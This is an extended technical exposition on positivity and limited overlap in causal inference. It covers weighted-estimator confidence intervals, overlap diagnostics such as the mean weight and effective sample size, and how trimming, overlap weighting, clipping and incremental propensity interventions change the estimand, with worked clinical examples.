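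Assumptions about outcomes can help even when treatment is highly predictable. A prognostic score summarizes everything in the covariates that bears on the potential outcomes, and the analyst then needs overlap only among cases with the same score. In the coin-toss example, severity alone was such a score, so the analyst could leave the coin out. This approach requires knowing which covariates affect the outcomes. If the analyst leaves out one that also influenced treatment, confounding returns.

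A stronger assumption is that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Then only part of the population needs good overlap, and the analyst applies the effect found there to everyone else. The clinic's figure of 0.74 for "always A" relied on this assumption for 30% of the patients.

### Confidence intervals when overlap is thin

The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can mislead even when every propensity is known and above zero. In the version of the clinic where 1% of severe patients receive A and 60% of those recover, the value of "always A" is 0.74. A sample of 1,000 patients contains about three severe patients on A, each with a weight of 100, but about one sample in 20 contains none. In those samples, importance weighting gives roughly 0.56 with a standard error of 0.028, just as it did when severe patients never received A, and the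 interval looks narrow and trustworthy. In *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) say such intervals tend to "fail silently".

A larger sample would solve this problem, since the smallest propensity is fixed at 0.01. With continuous covariates, larger samples can keep producing cases with smaller propensities and larger weights. Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, use a tail index, γ, to describe how common these cases are. The share of cases with a propensity below t is roughly proportional to t raised to the power γ − 1. If γ is 2, propensities near zero are spread evenly, and a tenth as many cases fall below 0.001 as below 0.01. If γ is 1.5, about a third as many do.

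Ma and Wang prove that the importance-weighted estimate is approximately normal in large samples if γ is at least 2. When γ is below 2, the weighted results have infinite variance. A few very large weights can dominate the average, and the estimate follows a heavy-tailed distribution that may be lopsided. The error also shrinks more slowly, typically in proportion to n^−(1 − 1/γ). With γ at 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four times.

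The standard bootstrap, which resamples the data to gauge uncertainty, fails in this situation too. Dropping cases with small propensities reduces the variance but introduces a bias that can be as large as the remaining random error. *Estimation and Inference for Moments of Ratios* (2017) raises the same concern about the common cutoff of 0.1. Ma and Wang use treated cases with small propensities to estimate the bias, subtract it, and recompute the corrected estimate on many much smaller subsamples to see how it varies. They warn that the correction can be unreliable if many cases have propensities at or very near zero, because it then depends on extrapolation.

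Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, reaches a more encouraging conclusion about a different estimator, the doubly robust one. It predicts every case's result with an outcome model, then corrects the predictions using the weighted errors among treated cases. Dorn raises very small propensities to a threshold that falls as the sample grows. The outcome model removes much of the resulting bias, and the ordinary interval can be valid even when γ is below 2 and the efficiency bound is infinite. In simulations with overlap this weak, 95% intervals contained the true value 93.5% of the time with 10,000 records and 95.3% with 100,000. In data on a heart-catheter procedure, the estimated increase in mortality for all patients was 6.1 percentage points (standard error 1.8). The usual approach, excluding patients with extreme propensities, dropped 18% of the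 sample and gave an estimate of 5.8 points (standard error 1.7).

These intervals are valid, but they may shrink very slowly. In the worst case, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The estimates of the outcome and propensity functions must also improve quickly enough as the sample grows. Dorn constructs cases where they don't and coverage falls to zero. Long covariate lists make this requirement harder to meet. If the two functions are equally smooth and the analyst assumes nothing else about their shape, Dorn's guarantees for 10 covariates require a smoothness level above 5 (roughly, five derivatives), or above about 7 when γ is below 2. Both thresholds rise in proportion to the number of covariates, so with 100 covariates an analyst would in practice need a further assumption, such as sparsity.

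Ma, Huang and Namkoong show how much a finding depends on assumptions about cases with poor overlap. They divide the cases into those with good overlap and those without, and use a normal confidence interval only for the first group's contribution to the average effect. For the rest, they assume that expected outcomes change by at most L per unit of distance between covariates, and allow for the worst error consistent with that limit. The analyst raises L until the finding no longer holds, then checks whether outcomes change that quickly where overlap is good. In one of their simulations, the common practice of choosing the cutoff that gives the shortest interval produced estimates that moved further from the truth as overlap worsened.

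Their method gave much shorter intervals than assuming the worst case for every record, with similar coverage. But the allowance for error grows with the distance to the nearest comparable cases, and distances grow with the number of covariates. Two random people are typically about 14 units apart on 100 independent covariates of unit variance, and about 141 units apart on 10,000. Unless L is very small, the range for cases with little comparable data can be too wide to be useful.

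## Measuring how much support the data have

After listing the actions that a question requires, an analyst can measure how well the records cover them. Many analysts skip this step. In *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of intensive-care research, 68% of the studies never mentioned positivity and 25% reported a check for violations. The checks range from a simple plot to a simulation of the whole analysis. They can reveal different gaps, and some give reassuring results when support is missing altogether.

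### Propensities and large weights

The most direct check is to count the cases of each kind that received each action, but this soon becomes impractical. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) describes a study of a social benefit with seven categorical covariates, such as income and household type. These combine into 4,320 kinds of person, so observing every kind both with and without the benefit would take at least 8,640 people.

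Analysts with many covariates therefore usually work with the propensity, which gives one number per case. They plot its distribution separately for the cases that received the action and those that didn't, and look for values that occur in only one group. In the clinic, every patient who received A had a propensity of 0.5 for A. Of the 650 who received B, 350 also had a propensity of 0.5, and the other 300 had 0. The gap appears in the plot as a bar at 0 for the B group only.

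Reducing the plot to a single number can hide the gap again. The overlap coefficient is the area that the two distributions share, from 0% when the groups are separate to 100% when they are identical. In the clinic it is 54%, because 350 of the 650 patients on B match the patients on A. Two groups that differ moderately and have no zero propensities could have the same coefficient.

Large weights are another warning sign. They belong to cases that received an action unusual for their kind, and the estimate depends heavily on those few cases. But only recorded actions have weights, so an action that nobody received can't produce a large one. The largest weight in the clinic is 2. Porter (2011) points out in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that when the number of cases with the unusual action falls from a few to none, the variance of the estimate can fall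 while its bias rises rapidly.

### The mean weight and the effective sample size

The average weight tests for missing support more directly. Its expected value is the probability that the target policy takes a supported action, so the clinic's mean of 0.7 for "always A" means that 30% of that policy's actions have no support. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of this average is about 0.03, so chance could not explain the shortfall from 1.

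Analysts often normalize the weights, which makes them average 1 whatever the support, so they need to calculate the mean for this check first. Many also use stabilized weights, which multiply each weight by the overall share of cases that received the same treatment. The average of these over all the clinic's patients is 0.895, which makes the gap in A look smaller because B has complete support. Averaging within each treatment group gives 0.7 for A and 1 for B.

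A mean weight of 1 doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. For that, analysts use the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of record i. If every result has the same variance σ² and the weights are fixed, the weighted average has variance σ² × Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². An ordinary average of m results has variance σ² / m. The formula for the effective sample size gives the value of m that makes these two variances equal.

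For example, suppose a logging policy takes action 2 with probability 0.05 and action 1 otherwise, while the target policy takes action 2 with probability 0.9. Of 1,000 records, 50 contain action 2 and have a weight of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. The other 950 have a weight of 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 16,211, so the effective sample size is about 62. Support is complete and the mean weight is 1, but 5% of the records carry 90% of the total weight. (With weights this uneven, the mean itself has a standard error of 0.12 across samples, so a value of 0.85 would not be good evidence of a gap.)

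The clinic has the opposite problem, because its effective sample size looks normal. With 1,000 patients, the 350 who received A each have a weight of 2, so the effective sample size is 700² / 1,400 = 350, exactly the number of patients who received A.

The earlier version of the clinic, where 1% of severe patients receive A, shows how misleading this can be. The table compares samples of 1,000 patients that happen to contain different numbers of severe patients on A. In each sample, the analyst knows the true propensities.

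| Severe patients on A in the sample | Largest weight | Mean weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1.0 | 32 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 38 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 56 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 350 |

The effective sample size is about eleven times as large in the last row as in the first, even though the last sample contains no information about how severe patients respond to A.

Hofstede argues that the usual formula is unsuitable for causal questions because the weights and the results both depend on the covariates. The proposed replacement compares the variance of the weighted estimate with the variance expected if treatment did not depend on the covariates, but it has a similar weakness. In simulations with 500 records, Hofstede gradually moved the covariates of the treated and untreated groups apart. The new measure fell at first, as it should. But once the group means were more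 than about 2 apart, the version for plain importance weighting began to rise, and beyond 7 it equaled the full sample size. By then everyone was almost certain to receive the treatment they got, so every weight was close to 1. The mean weight would reveal this failure, because half the people received treatment and the mean weight for "treat everyone" would therefore be about 0.5.

### Errors in the propensity model

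In most observational studies the analyst has to estimate the propensities, and every check so far depends on those estimates. A smooth model can estimate a positive propensity where the true one is zero. Suppose a different clinic grades severity from 0 to 3 and has 250 patients in each grade. Doctors give A to half the patients in grades 0 to 2 and to nobody in grade 3. An analyst fits a logistic regression in which the log odds of receiving A change by the same amount with each grade.

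| Severity grade | Share who received A | Fitted propensity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 |

The fitted curve can't stay level and then drop to zero, so it slopes down gradually and gives grade 3 a propensity of 0.16, well above zero. A plot of these propensities shows no gap. The mean weight for "always A" is 0.93, when the true propensities would give 0.75. Comparing predicted and actual numbers within each grade does reveal the error, because the model predicts 41 patients on A in grade 3 and there are none. The effective sample size doesn't help here. It barely changed when Hofstede fitted a simple logistic regression to treatments that also depended on an interaction and a squared term.

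A very flexible model has the reverse problem and can estimate a propensity of zero when the true value is well above zero. Suppose doctors assign 1,000 patients to A or B by tossing a fair coin, and the model divides them into 250 groups of four and estimates the propensity to receive A separately in each group. The chance that nobody in a given group receives A is 1 in 16, so about 16 groups will have an estimated propensity of zero when the true value is 0.5. Estimating each patient's propensity with a model fitted to other patients reduces this problem.

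The propensity model has to account for the confounders, and predicting treatment accurately is valuable only as far as it helps with that. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* warns that relying on measures of prediction alone can produce worse causal estimates. The clinic's coin toss is an extreme example, because it predicts treatment perfectly for mild patients but isn't a confounder. *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator* (Wang, Petersen and colleagues, 2006) describes a milder case, a covariate that strongly affects treatment but is only a weak confounder. Leaving it out introduces a little confounding, while including it can cause a much larger bias through sparse data. In a randomized trial with equal groups, overlap is as good as it can be even though no model predicts treatment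 better than chance.

### Searching for the groups without support

A plot of propensities doesn't show which patients lack support. *A Discriminative Approach for Finding and Characterizing Positivity Violations Using Decision Trees* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) proposes splitting the cases repeatedly by their covariates so that each group is as one-sided in treatment as possible. This produces a list of groups that a doctor can read and question. In the clinic, the tree would split on severity and show that 0 of 300 severe patients received A.

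A count of zero is stronger evidence of a low propensity when the group is larger. At the usual 95% confidence level, 0 out of 300 is compatible with propensities up to roughly 1%, and 0 out of 15 with propensities up to about 18%. These limits are too low for groups that the tree selected because they were one-sided, so an analyst should repeat the count on records that were not used to build the tree.

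In *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) propose a formal test of overlap. They calculate an upper confidence limit for the floor on the propensities without assuming a form for the treatment model. A simple test of this kind uses the fact that, with a floor of 0.1, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 90% when predicting treatment. Suppose an analyst trains a classifier on half the records and it is right for 930 of the 1,000 cases in the other half. If the floor held, the probability of 930 or more correct predictions would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the analyst can reject that floor, however crude the classifier.

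Such tests can provide evidence against overlap but can't establish it, because a small group with no support may affect the data too little to notice. In the clinic, the best classifier guesses B for severe patients and is always right, but it is right only half the time for mild ones. Its overall accuracy is 65%, far below the 90% limit, even though 30% of patients have a propensity of zero.

Clinical knowledge also helps to define these groups. In *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers*, Olarte Parra, Waernbaum and colleagues (2022) compared Swedish patients whose kidney treatment began with a transplant with those who started on dialysis. Almost everyone in the transplant group could have started on dialysis, but it was less clear which dialysis patients could have had a transplant immediately. Restricting the study to the waiting list would have missed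 patients with a living donor, and the register did not identify these patients. The investigators therefore used statistical and clinical arguments to define the study population.

### Simulating the bias of an estimator

None of these checks shows how far a gap or a near-gap might shift the estimate. Wang and colleagues proposed a simulation for this purpose, the parametric bootstrap, which Petersen and colleagues later extended to other estimators. It has four steps:

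1. Fit a treatment model and an outcome model to the real records.
2. Draw cases from the real records, keep their covariates, and use the two models to generate a new treatment and result for each.
3. Repeat this many times and apply the estimator to each simulated dataset.
4. Compare the average estimate with the true effect in the simulated world, which is known because the outcome model defines it.

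The difference is an estimate of the bias. Wang and colleagues separate this into bias from structural violations and bias from limited samples.

In the original clinic, the outcome model has to supply a recovery rate for severe patients on A. If that rate is 0.6, the true value of "always A" in the simulated world is 0.74. Importance weighting still gives 0.56 on average, because simulated severe patients never receive A, so the estimated bias is −0.18. If the rate is 0.8, the estimated bias is −0.24. The simulation detects the gap in both cases, but the size of the estimated bias depends on a guessed recovery rate for patients the data don't contain. A smooth propensity model can prevent detection, because it would assign A to some simulated severe patients even though no severe patient in the clinic received it.

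Porter, one of Petersen's co-authors, tested the method on three kinds of simulated data, with 250 samples of each. The analyst's models had the correct form throughout. The last column averages over the first ten samples.

| True propensities | Records per sample | True effect | Bias of the weighted estimate | Share of bias that the bootstrap found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.92 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.006 | (bias negligible) |
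| 0.001 to 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.54 | 78% |
| 0.001 to 1, with one covariate almost determining treatment | 200 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 35% |

In the second row, the usual formula gave a standard error of about 0.20, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.83. Without the bootstrap, an analyst with any one of these ten samples would have had little reason to distrust the result. In all ten, the bootstrap estimated a bias larger than the reported standard error.

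The third row shows how the method can miss a problem. Porter let an automatic procedure choose the covariates for the outcome model, and the procedure dropped the one that almost determined treatment. The simulated data then depended less on the sparse cases, and for estimates based on the outcome model alone, the bootstrap detected only 9% of the bias. Forcing the estimated propensity into the outcome model raised that share to 55%.

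Porter recommends treating the bootstrap's bias estimate as a warning and advises against subtracting it from the result. The warning applies when the estimated bias is at least as large as the standard error, or when correcting for it would change the conclusion. A low estimate offers limited reassurance because the method omits bias from models of the wrong form.

Porter also applied it to 401 occasions when patients with HIV began a treatment that included the drug lopinavir, to test whether two mutations in the virus weakened the response after adjustment for 35 covariates. One mutation was present in 25% of cases. Its estimated effect was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale of viral load, with a standard error of 0.13 and an estimated bias of only −0.01. The other was present in 1% of cases, or about four. A doubly robust estimate put its effect at 2.85, with a misleadingly small standard error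 of 0.14. The estimated bias was −0.37, and when Porter recalculated the standard error by resampling the real records, it came to 2.77, so the data contained essentially no information about the second mutation.

Analysts often build realistic test data by resampling real people and generating only the results, a form of plasmode simulation. Shaw (2025) shows that if each person keeps the treatment they actually received, a person with given covariates always has the same treatment, so positivity fails in the simulated data. The simulation then creates the problem it is meant to measure, and importance weighting is biased even with a correct propensity model. Generating each person's treatment anew, as in the second step above, avoids this.

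### How estimators perform as overlap falls

*Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (Aurensanz-Crespo, Rodríguez-Leal and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods while reducing the overlap coefficient from 80% to 20%: matching on the propensity, importance weighting with normalized weights, prediction from an outcome model, and targeted maximum likelihood estimation, a doubly robust method. When the treated and untreated groups are equally large, a coefficient of 50% means that the best possible classifier predicts treatment correctly 75% of the time. The earlier example with 100 weakly predictive facts had an accuracy of 84%, which corresponds to an overlap of about 32%.

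For the average effect on everyone, bias was low when overlap exceeded 50% and grew quickly below that. At low overlap, the 95% confidence intervals of all four methods contained the true effect far less often than they should. Weighting and the doubly robust method were the most reliable overall. Matching had less bias than the others at low overlap but the largest mean squared error at 35% and 20% overlap. Prediction from the outcome model started to fail at a higher overlap than the other methods, at 65% when the treatment effect was strong, and larger samples made its intervals less reliable.

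The ranking changed for the effect on the treated. Prediction from the outcome model had the least bias, and its intervals performed well at every level of overlap when there were more than 500 records. The other methods' errors grew sharply when overlap fell below 50%, especially for matching and the doubly robust method.

The simulation design probably explains part of this reversal. Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues describe their models as correctly specified, but the simulated treatment has no effect on people with propensities below 0.5 and a sudden effect above that point. The logistic outcome model can't reproduce this jump, so it mispredicts how untreated people would fare with treatment. Estimating the effect on the treated instead requires predictions of how treated people would fare without treatment, and the model had the right form for these. An analyst with real data would not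 know whether the outcome model was right in the region where comparable cases are scarce.

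## How trimming, overlap weights and clipping change what is estimated

When these checks find cases with little or no support, an analyst can drop those cases or give them less weight. Either step usually makes the estimate more precise, but it also changes the estimand, because the result describes a different mix of people.

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, cover many of these methods with one formula. Let τ(x) be the average effect of a treatment among cases of kind x, and let h(x) be the weight the analyst gives those cases. The estimand is

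τ(h) = Σₓ P(x) h(x) τ(x) / Σₓ P(x) h(x)

The choice of h determines the target population. Usually h depends only on the propensity of treatment, e. Setting h to 1 gives the average effect for everyone, and setting it to e gives the average effect for the treated. Trimming sets h to 1 for propensities between a cutoff α and 1 − α, and to 0 for the rest. Overlap weighting sets h to e(1 − e), which is largest when e is 0.5 and falls to zero as e approaches 0 or 1.

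For example, suppose a drug has different effects on recovery in three groups of patients.

| Group | Share of patients | Propensity | Effect on recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The next table applies the formula to these groups. Its standard errors are for 1,000 patients in exactly these proportions, with results that have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group.

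| Target population | h | Group 1's share of the weight | Average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 30% | −0.010 | 0.068 |
| Treated | e | 1.4% | 0.170 | 0.043 |
| Untreated | 1 − e | 50% | −0.138 | 0.106 |
| Trimmed at 0.1 | 1 if e is between 0.1 and 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.157 | 0.041 |
| Overlap-weighted | e(1 − e) | 3.6% | 0.121 | 0.039 |

Each row is correct for the quantity it estimates, but the sign differs between rows. The estimate for everyone is compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The trimmed estimate is nearly four standard errors above zero, so a reader who saw only that estimate would conclude that the drug works. The difference comes from group 1, which has 300 of the 1,000 patients but only six who took the drug. If the drug had the same effect in every group, all five rows would show that effect and differ only in precision.

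The formula also shows that the records identify τ(h) despite missing support if h is zero wherever the propensity is 0 or 1. In the original clinic, severe patients never received A, so trimming and overlap weighting both give them a weight of zero. Both methods return 0.10, the effect of A over B among mild patients.

Matching also changes the population, even if the analyst never writes down an h. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* (Shiba and Kawahara, 2021) points out that matching treated people to untreated people with similar propensities discards anyone without a match. The result applies to the people who remain.

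### Where the cutoff of 0.1 comes from

For decades, analysts trimmed their samples by informal rules. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) looked for the subpopulation whose average effect can be estimated most precisely from the data. They start from the variance within a single group.

A group with share P(x) of n records has about nP(x)e treated cases and nP(x)(1 − e) untreated ones. If results have the same variance σ² everywhere, the difference between the two averages has variance

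σ² / (nP(x)) × [1/e + 1/(1 − e)] = σ² k(x) / (nP(x)), where k(x) = 1 / [e(1 − e)]

So k measures how hard it is to learn the effect in that group. k is 4 when the propensity is 0.5 and about 51 when the propensity is 0.02.

Now suppose the analyst keeps a share q of the population, and k averages k̄ among the cases kept. The variance of their average effect is σ²/n times k̄/q. Dropping difficult cases lowers k̄, but it also lowers q, so the analyst has to balance the two. Adding back a small share s of cases with difficulty k changes the ratio to

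(q k̄ + s k) / (q + s)²

The numerator grows by a fraction sk / (qk̄) and the denominator by about 2s / q. The variance therefore falls if k is less than 2k̄ and rises if k is more. The best rule is to keep a case when its k is at most twice the average among the cases kept. Since k is the same for e and 1 − e, this is a symmetric cutoff on the propensity, with α solving

1 / [α(1 − α)] = 2 × (average of k among cases with propensities between α and 1 − α)

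The rule keeps everyone if no case in the whole population has a k above twice the average. In the three-group example, k averages 4.6 across groups 2 and 3, so the limit is 9.3, which corresponds to a cutoff of about 0.12. Group 1 is far outside that cutoff.

The optimal cutoff varies between populations, but often not by much. If propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 0.102. Crump and colleagues tried bell-shaped, skewed and U-shaped distributions, and a fixed cutoff of 0.1 never gave a variance more than 4% above the minimum. The published version, *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2009), recommends 0.1 as a rule of thumb.

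The rule works less well when treatment is rare. Li and colleagues calculated variances for two normally distributed groups whose means differ by one standard deviation, with one group 20 times as large as the other. Trimming at 0.1 raised the variance by a third because it removed so much of the sample. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) reports simulations in which standard errors were smallest with cutoffs of 0.025 to 0.05.

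Trimming can remove most of a dataset even when it works as intended. Crump and colleagues applied their optimal rule to 185 participants in a job-training program and 2,490 people from a national survey. In the year before the program, the participants had earned about $1,500 on average and the survey group about $19,000. The rule kept 129 participants and 183 survey members, or 12% of the sample. The variance of the estimated effect for this group was 40% of the variance of the estimate for all participants. Crump and colleagues compared estimates for nine target populations, which differed in sign, but the standard errors were too large for any firm conclusion.

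A cutoff can also be useful when an algorithm chose the actions and the analyst can calculate what else it might have done. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) estimates each propensity from the exposure that occurred and M counterfactual ones. The estimate is right on average, but its inverse is on average too large, by a proportion of about (1 − e) / (Me), where e is the true propensity. With M at 1,000, the error is about 0.1% for a propensity of 0.5 and about 10% for a propensity of 0.01, so trimming low propensities removes the cases with the largest errors.

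### Overlap weights and the smallest variance

Trimming treats a patient with a propensity of 0.101 as a full member of the population and a patient with 0.099 as no member at all. Overlap weights replace this step with a gradual decline, and they have the smallest possible variance if results are equally variable everywhere. For any h, the variance from the previous derivation becomes

V(h) = (σ²/n) × Σₓ P(x) h(x)² k(x) / [Σₓ P(x) h(x)]²

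The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

[Σₓ P(x) h(x)]² ≤ [Σₓ P(x) h(x)² k(x)] × [Σₓ P(x) / k(x)]

so V(h) can never be less than σ²/n divided by Σₓ P(x) e(1 − e). The two sides are equal only when h is proportional to 1/k, which is e(1 − e). This is the ordinary rule for combining independent estimates, which weights each one by the inverse of its variance.

Overlap weighting gives each treated case a weight of 1 − e and each untreated case a weight of e. In group 1, the six treated patients each count for 0.98 and the 294 untreated patients each count for 0.02, so the weights on each side add up to 5.88. No weight can exceed 1, whereas importance weighting would give each of the six treated patients a weight of 50.

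Some analysts estimate this quantity without meaning to. Li and colleagues show that an ordinary regression with a separate intercept for each kind of case and a single treatment coefficient uses the same weights. Someone who runs that regression on the three groups and reads the coefficient as the average effect for everyone would report about 0.12, when that average is actually −0.01.

When the propensities come from a logistic regression, overlap weighting makes the treated and untreated averages of every covariate in the model exactly equal, even if the model is wrong. In the earlier clinic with four severity grades, doctors never gave A to patients in grade 3, but the fitted propensity for them was 0.16. Overlap weights based on that model bring the average grade to about 1.2 in both groups, so a table of averages would not show that grade 3 patients make up about a fifth of the weight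 among patients on B and none of it among patients on A.

### What clipping does to the target policy

Clipping keeps every record but replaces any importance weight above a limit M with M. In the expected estimate, each action's weight is multiplied by its propensity, and

π₀(a | x) × min[π(a | x) / π₀(a | x), M] = min[π(a | x), M × π₀(a | x)]

Importance weighting with weights clipped at M evaluates a rule that takes each action with the target policy's probability or M times the propensity, whichever is smaller. These probabilities can add up to less than 1.

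In the earlier example with two actions, the target policy takes action 2 with probability 0.9, the propensity is 0.05 and the weight is 18. Clipping the weight at M = 10 reduces action 2's effective probability to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The missing 0.4 is not reassigned to action 1, so it counts as zero reward. Suppose action 1 succeeds 60% of the time and action 2 succeeds 80% of the time. The target policy's true value is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78, but the clipped estimate averages 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46. If the analyst instead scores success as 0 and failure as −1, then adds 1 at the end, the clipped estimate averages 0.86.

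Normalizing the clipped weights removes this dependence on the scale. The estimate then converges to 0.46 / 0.6, or about 0.77. This is the value of a policy that takes action 2 with probability 5/6, not the policy the analyst set out to evaluate. When there are several kinds of case, normalizing over the whole sample also shifts weight toward the kinds that clipping affected least.

Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 records and no normalization, clipping at 10 lowers the standard error in this example from 0.111 to 0.062, but it adds a bias of −0.32, so the typical error (root mean squared error) roughly triples. With only 50 records, clipping lowers the typical error from 0.50 to 0.42. Raising the limit as the sample grows can eventually remove the bias. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that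 such methods help only with gaps that arise by chance.

Clipping causes another problem when the estimand is a treatment effect. In the three-group example, a limit of 10 cuts the treated patients' weight in group 1 from 50 to 10, so they represent only a fifth of their group, while the untreated patients, with weights near 1, still represent all of it. Subtracting one average from the other then compares two different populations, which brings back the confounding that the weights were supposed to remove. Liu and colleagues list a version that avoids this by applying the same h to treated and untreated patients, with h equal to e/α when the propensity e is below α. With α at 0.1, this gives an average effect of 0.113.

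### Changing the treatment rule and keeping the population

An analyst can keep every patient in the target population and ask about a smaller change in treatment. Kennedy's proposal, mentioned earlier, multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by a number δ. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, defines the new probability of treatment as

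q(x) = δe(x) / [δe(x) + 1 − e(x)]

With δ at 1.5, a propensity of 50% rises to 60% and one of 5% rises to 7.3%, while propensities of 0 and 1 stay where they are. For a single decision, the average result under the rule is

ψ(δ) = Σₓ P(x) × [q(x) E(Y | x, treated) + (1 − q(x)) E(Y | x, untreated)]

A term with a q of zero drops out, so it doesn't matter that the records contain no treated cases of that kind. The importance weight of a treated case is q/e, or δ / (δe + 1 − e). When δ is above 1, this weight never exceeds δ, so small propensities can't make it arbitrarily large.

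Kennedy recommends calculating the result for a range of δ values. In the three-group example, 42% of patients currently receive the drug.

| Odds multiplied by | Patients treated | Change in recovery rate | Standard error with 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | +0.011 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 63% | +0.017 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 90% | −0.042 | 0.042 |

A moderate increase in use would help slightly, because most of the additional patients would come from groups 2 and 3. Raising use toward 100% would add patients from group 1, where the drug does harm. The estimate also becomes less precise as δ grows, because it relies more on the six treated patients in group 1.

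Raising δ very slightly above 1 raises everyone's odds of treatment a little, and each group's propensity then rises in proportion to e(1 − e). Overlap weights use the same proportions, so the overlap-weighted effect, 0.121, is the average effect on the additional patients who would be treated under this policy.

Kennedy concedes that incremental effects are more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how results would vary with the amount of treatment, but they don't tell a doctor which patients to treat, and a hospital can't directly order its staff to double the odds of treatment. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, add that incremental effects can be especially useful for repeated decisions, where positivity is more likely to fail. Similar shifts exist for continuous doses.

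### Whether the new question is worth answering

Supporters and critics agree that these methods change the question, but disagree about how much the original question mattered. Li and colleagues argue that the average effect for everyone often describes something nobody would do, such as giving a drug to patients whom it is known to harm. Many datasets are also convenience samples, so "everyone in the data" may not be a population of special interest. Researchers running randomized trials accept a similar compromise when they recruit unrepresentative volunteers to get a trustworthy comparison.

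The argument for overlap weights is based on equipoise, the situation in which doctors are unsure or divided about which treatment is better. Overlap weights give the most weight to patients who could plausibly have received either treatment, and these may be the patients for whom doctors most need evidence. For someone deciding about a patient in group 2, an estimate dominated by groups 2 and 3 is far more useful than an average that includes group 1.

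That case depends on what an intermediate propensity means. *Nicotine dependence among critically ill COVID-19 patients* applies overlap weights and describes current versus never dependence as in "clinical equipoise" because the weighted groups are the same size and have the same average covariates. The weights had balanced the measured covariates, but equipoise in the medical sense requires evidence about how people choose, and doctors do not choose whether a patient is dependent on nicotine.

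Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) object that a result for the overlap population may not represent the people policymakers care about. The objection is strongest when the propensity is low for a reason related to the effect. For example, doctors may avoid a drug in group 1 because they expect it to do harm. Trimming then removes the patients with the worst effects, and the average over the remaining patients makes the drug look better than it would be in general use. Even with a narrow confidence interval, the 0.157 would mislead a health service that plans to offer the drug to everyone.

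Crump and colleagues make a more modest claim than Li and colleagues. They regard their optimal subpopulation as a convenient summary of what the data can show, without arguing that it is of interest in itself. They suggest it for questions such as whether a treatment affects at least some group, and recommend reporting it alongside the estimate for the full population. This seems the sounder default. An overlap-weighted effect is enough on its own when the decision concerns patients whose treatment is in real doubt or a slight expansion of current use. Otherwise it doesn't answer the original question, and an analyst who needs that answer has to add assumptions or report bounds on the original estimand.

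### Reporting a changed estimand

A report should describe its estimand clearly enough for readers to recognize the population. *Initial Red Cell Infusion Rate and Escalation of Respiratory Support* gives the essentials in its methods section, which specifies a 12-hour difference in risk between faster and slower transfusion and the population targeted by overlap weighting. This method gives the most weight to patients who might have received either rate.

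Readers also need to know who was dropped. "Patients with propensities below 0.1" is hard to interpret because nobody can see a patient's propensity. A description by age, diagnosis or severity is more useful, and the decision trees described earlier can help produce one. In *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, for example, trimming could exclude people over 40. Overlap weighting drops nobody with a propensity strictly between 0 and 1, so readers instead need a table of the weighted population's characteristics, which the nicotine study provides.

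The report should also show how the answer depends on the cutoff. Li and colleagues compared health spending by White and Hispanic adults in the United States in 2009, adjusting for 29 covariates. Their importance-weighted estimates of the gap changed a great deal depending on how they handled extreme propensities.

| Propensities left unchanged | Gap after discarding the others | Gap after truncating the others |
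|---|---|---|
| All | $512 | $512 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | $446 | $510 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | $1,247 | $1,012 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | $1,166 | $1,347 |

An investigator who reported only one of these figures could have chosen a small gap or a large one. Overlap weights gave an estimate of $1,292, with a standard error of about $160. They don't require a cutoff, but $1,292 may not be the right figure for all White and Hispanic adults. Different methods sometimes give similar estimates. Using the heart-catheter data, Li and colleagues estimated that the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 6.5 percentage points with overlap weights and 5.9 with ordinary importance weights.

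Fixing the cutoff before looking at the results prevents an analyst from choosing one that gives a convenient answer, which is why the rules of both Crump and Li use only covariates and treatments. *Rate doubly robust estimation for weighted average treatment effects* (2025) warns that when a study of several hospitals calculates the cutoff from the data, each hospital may end up with a different target population, so a difference between their results need not mean that the treatment works differently. Crump and colleagues' standard errors apply to the effect in the selected subpopulation and don't include uncertainty about which subpopulation is optimal.

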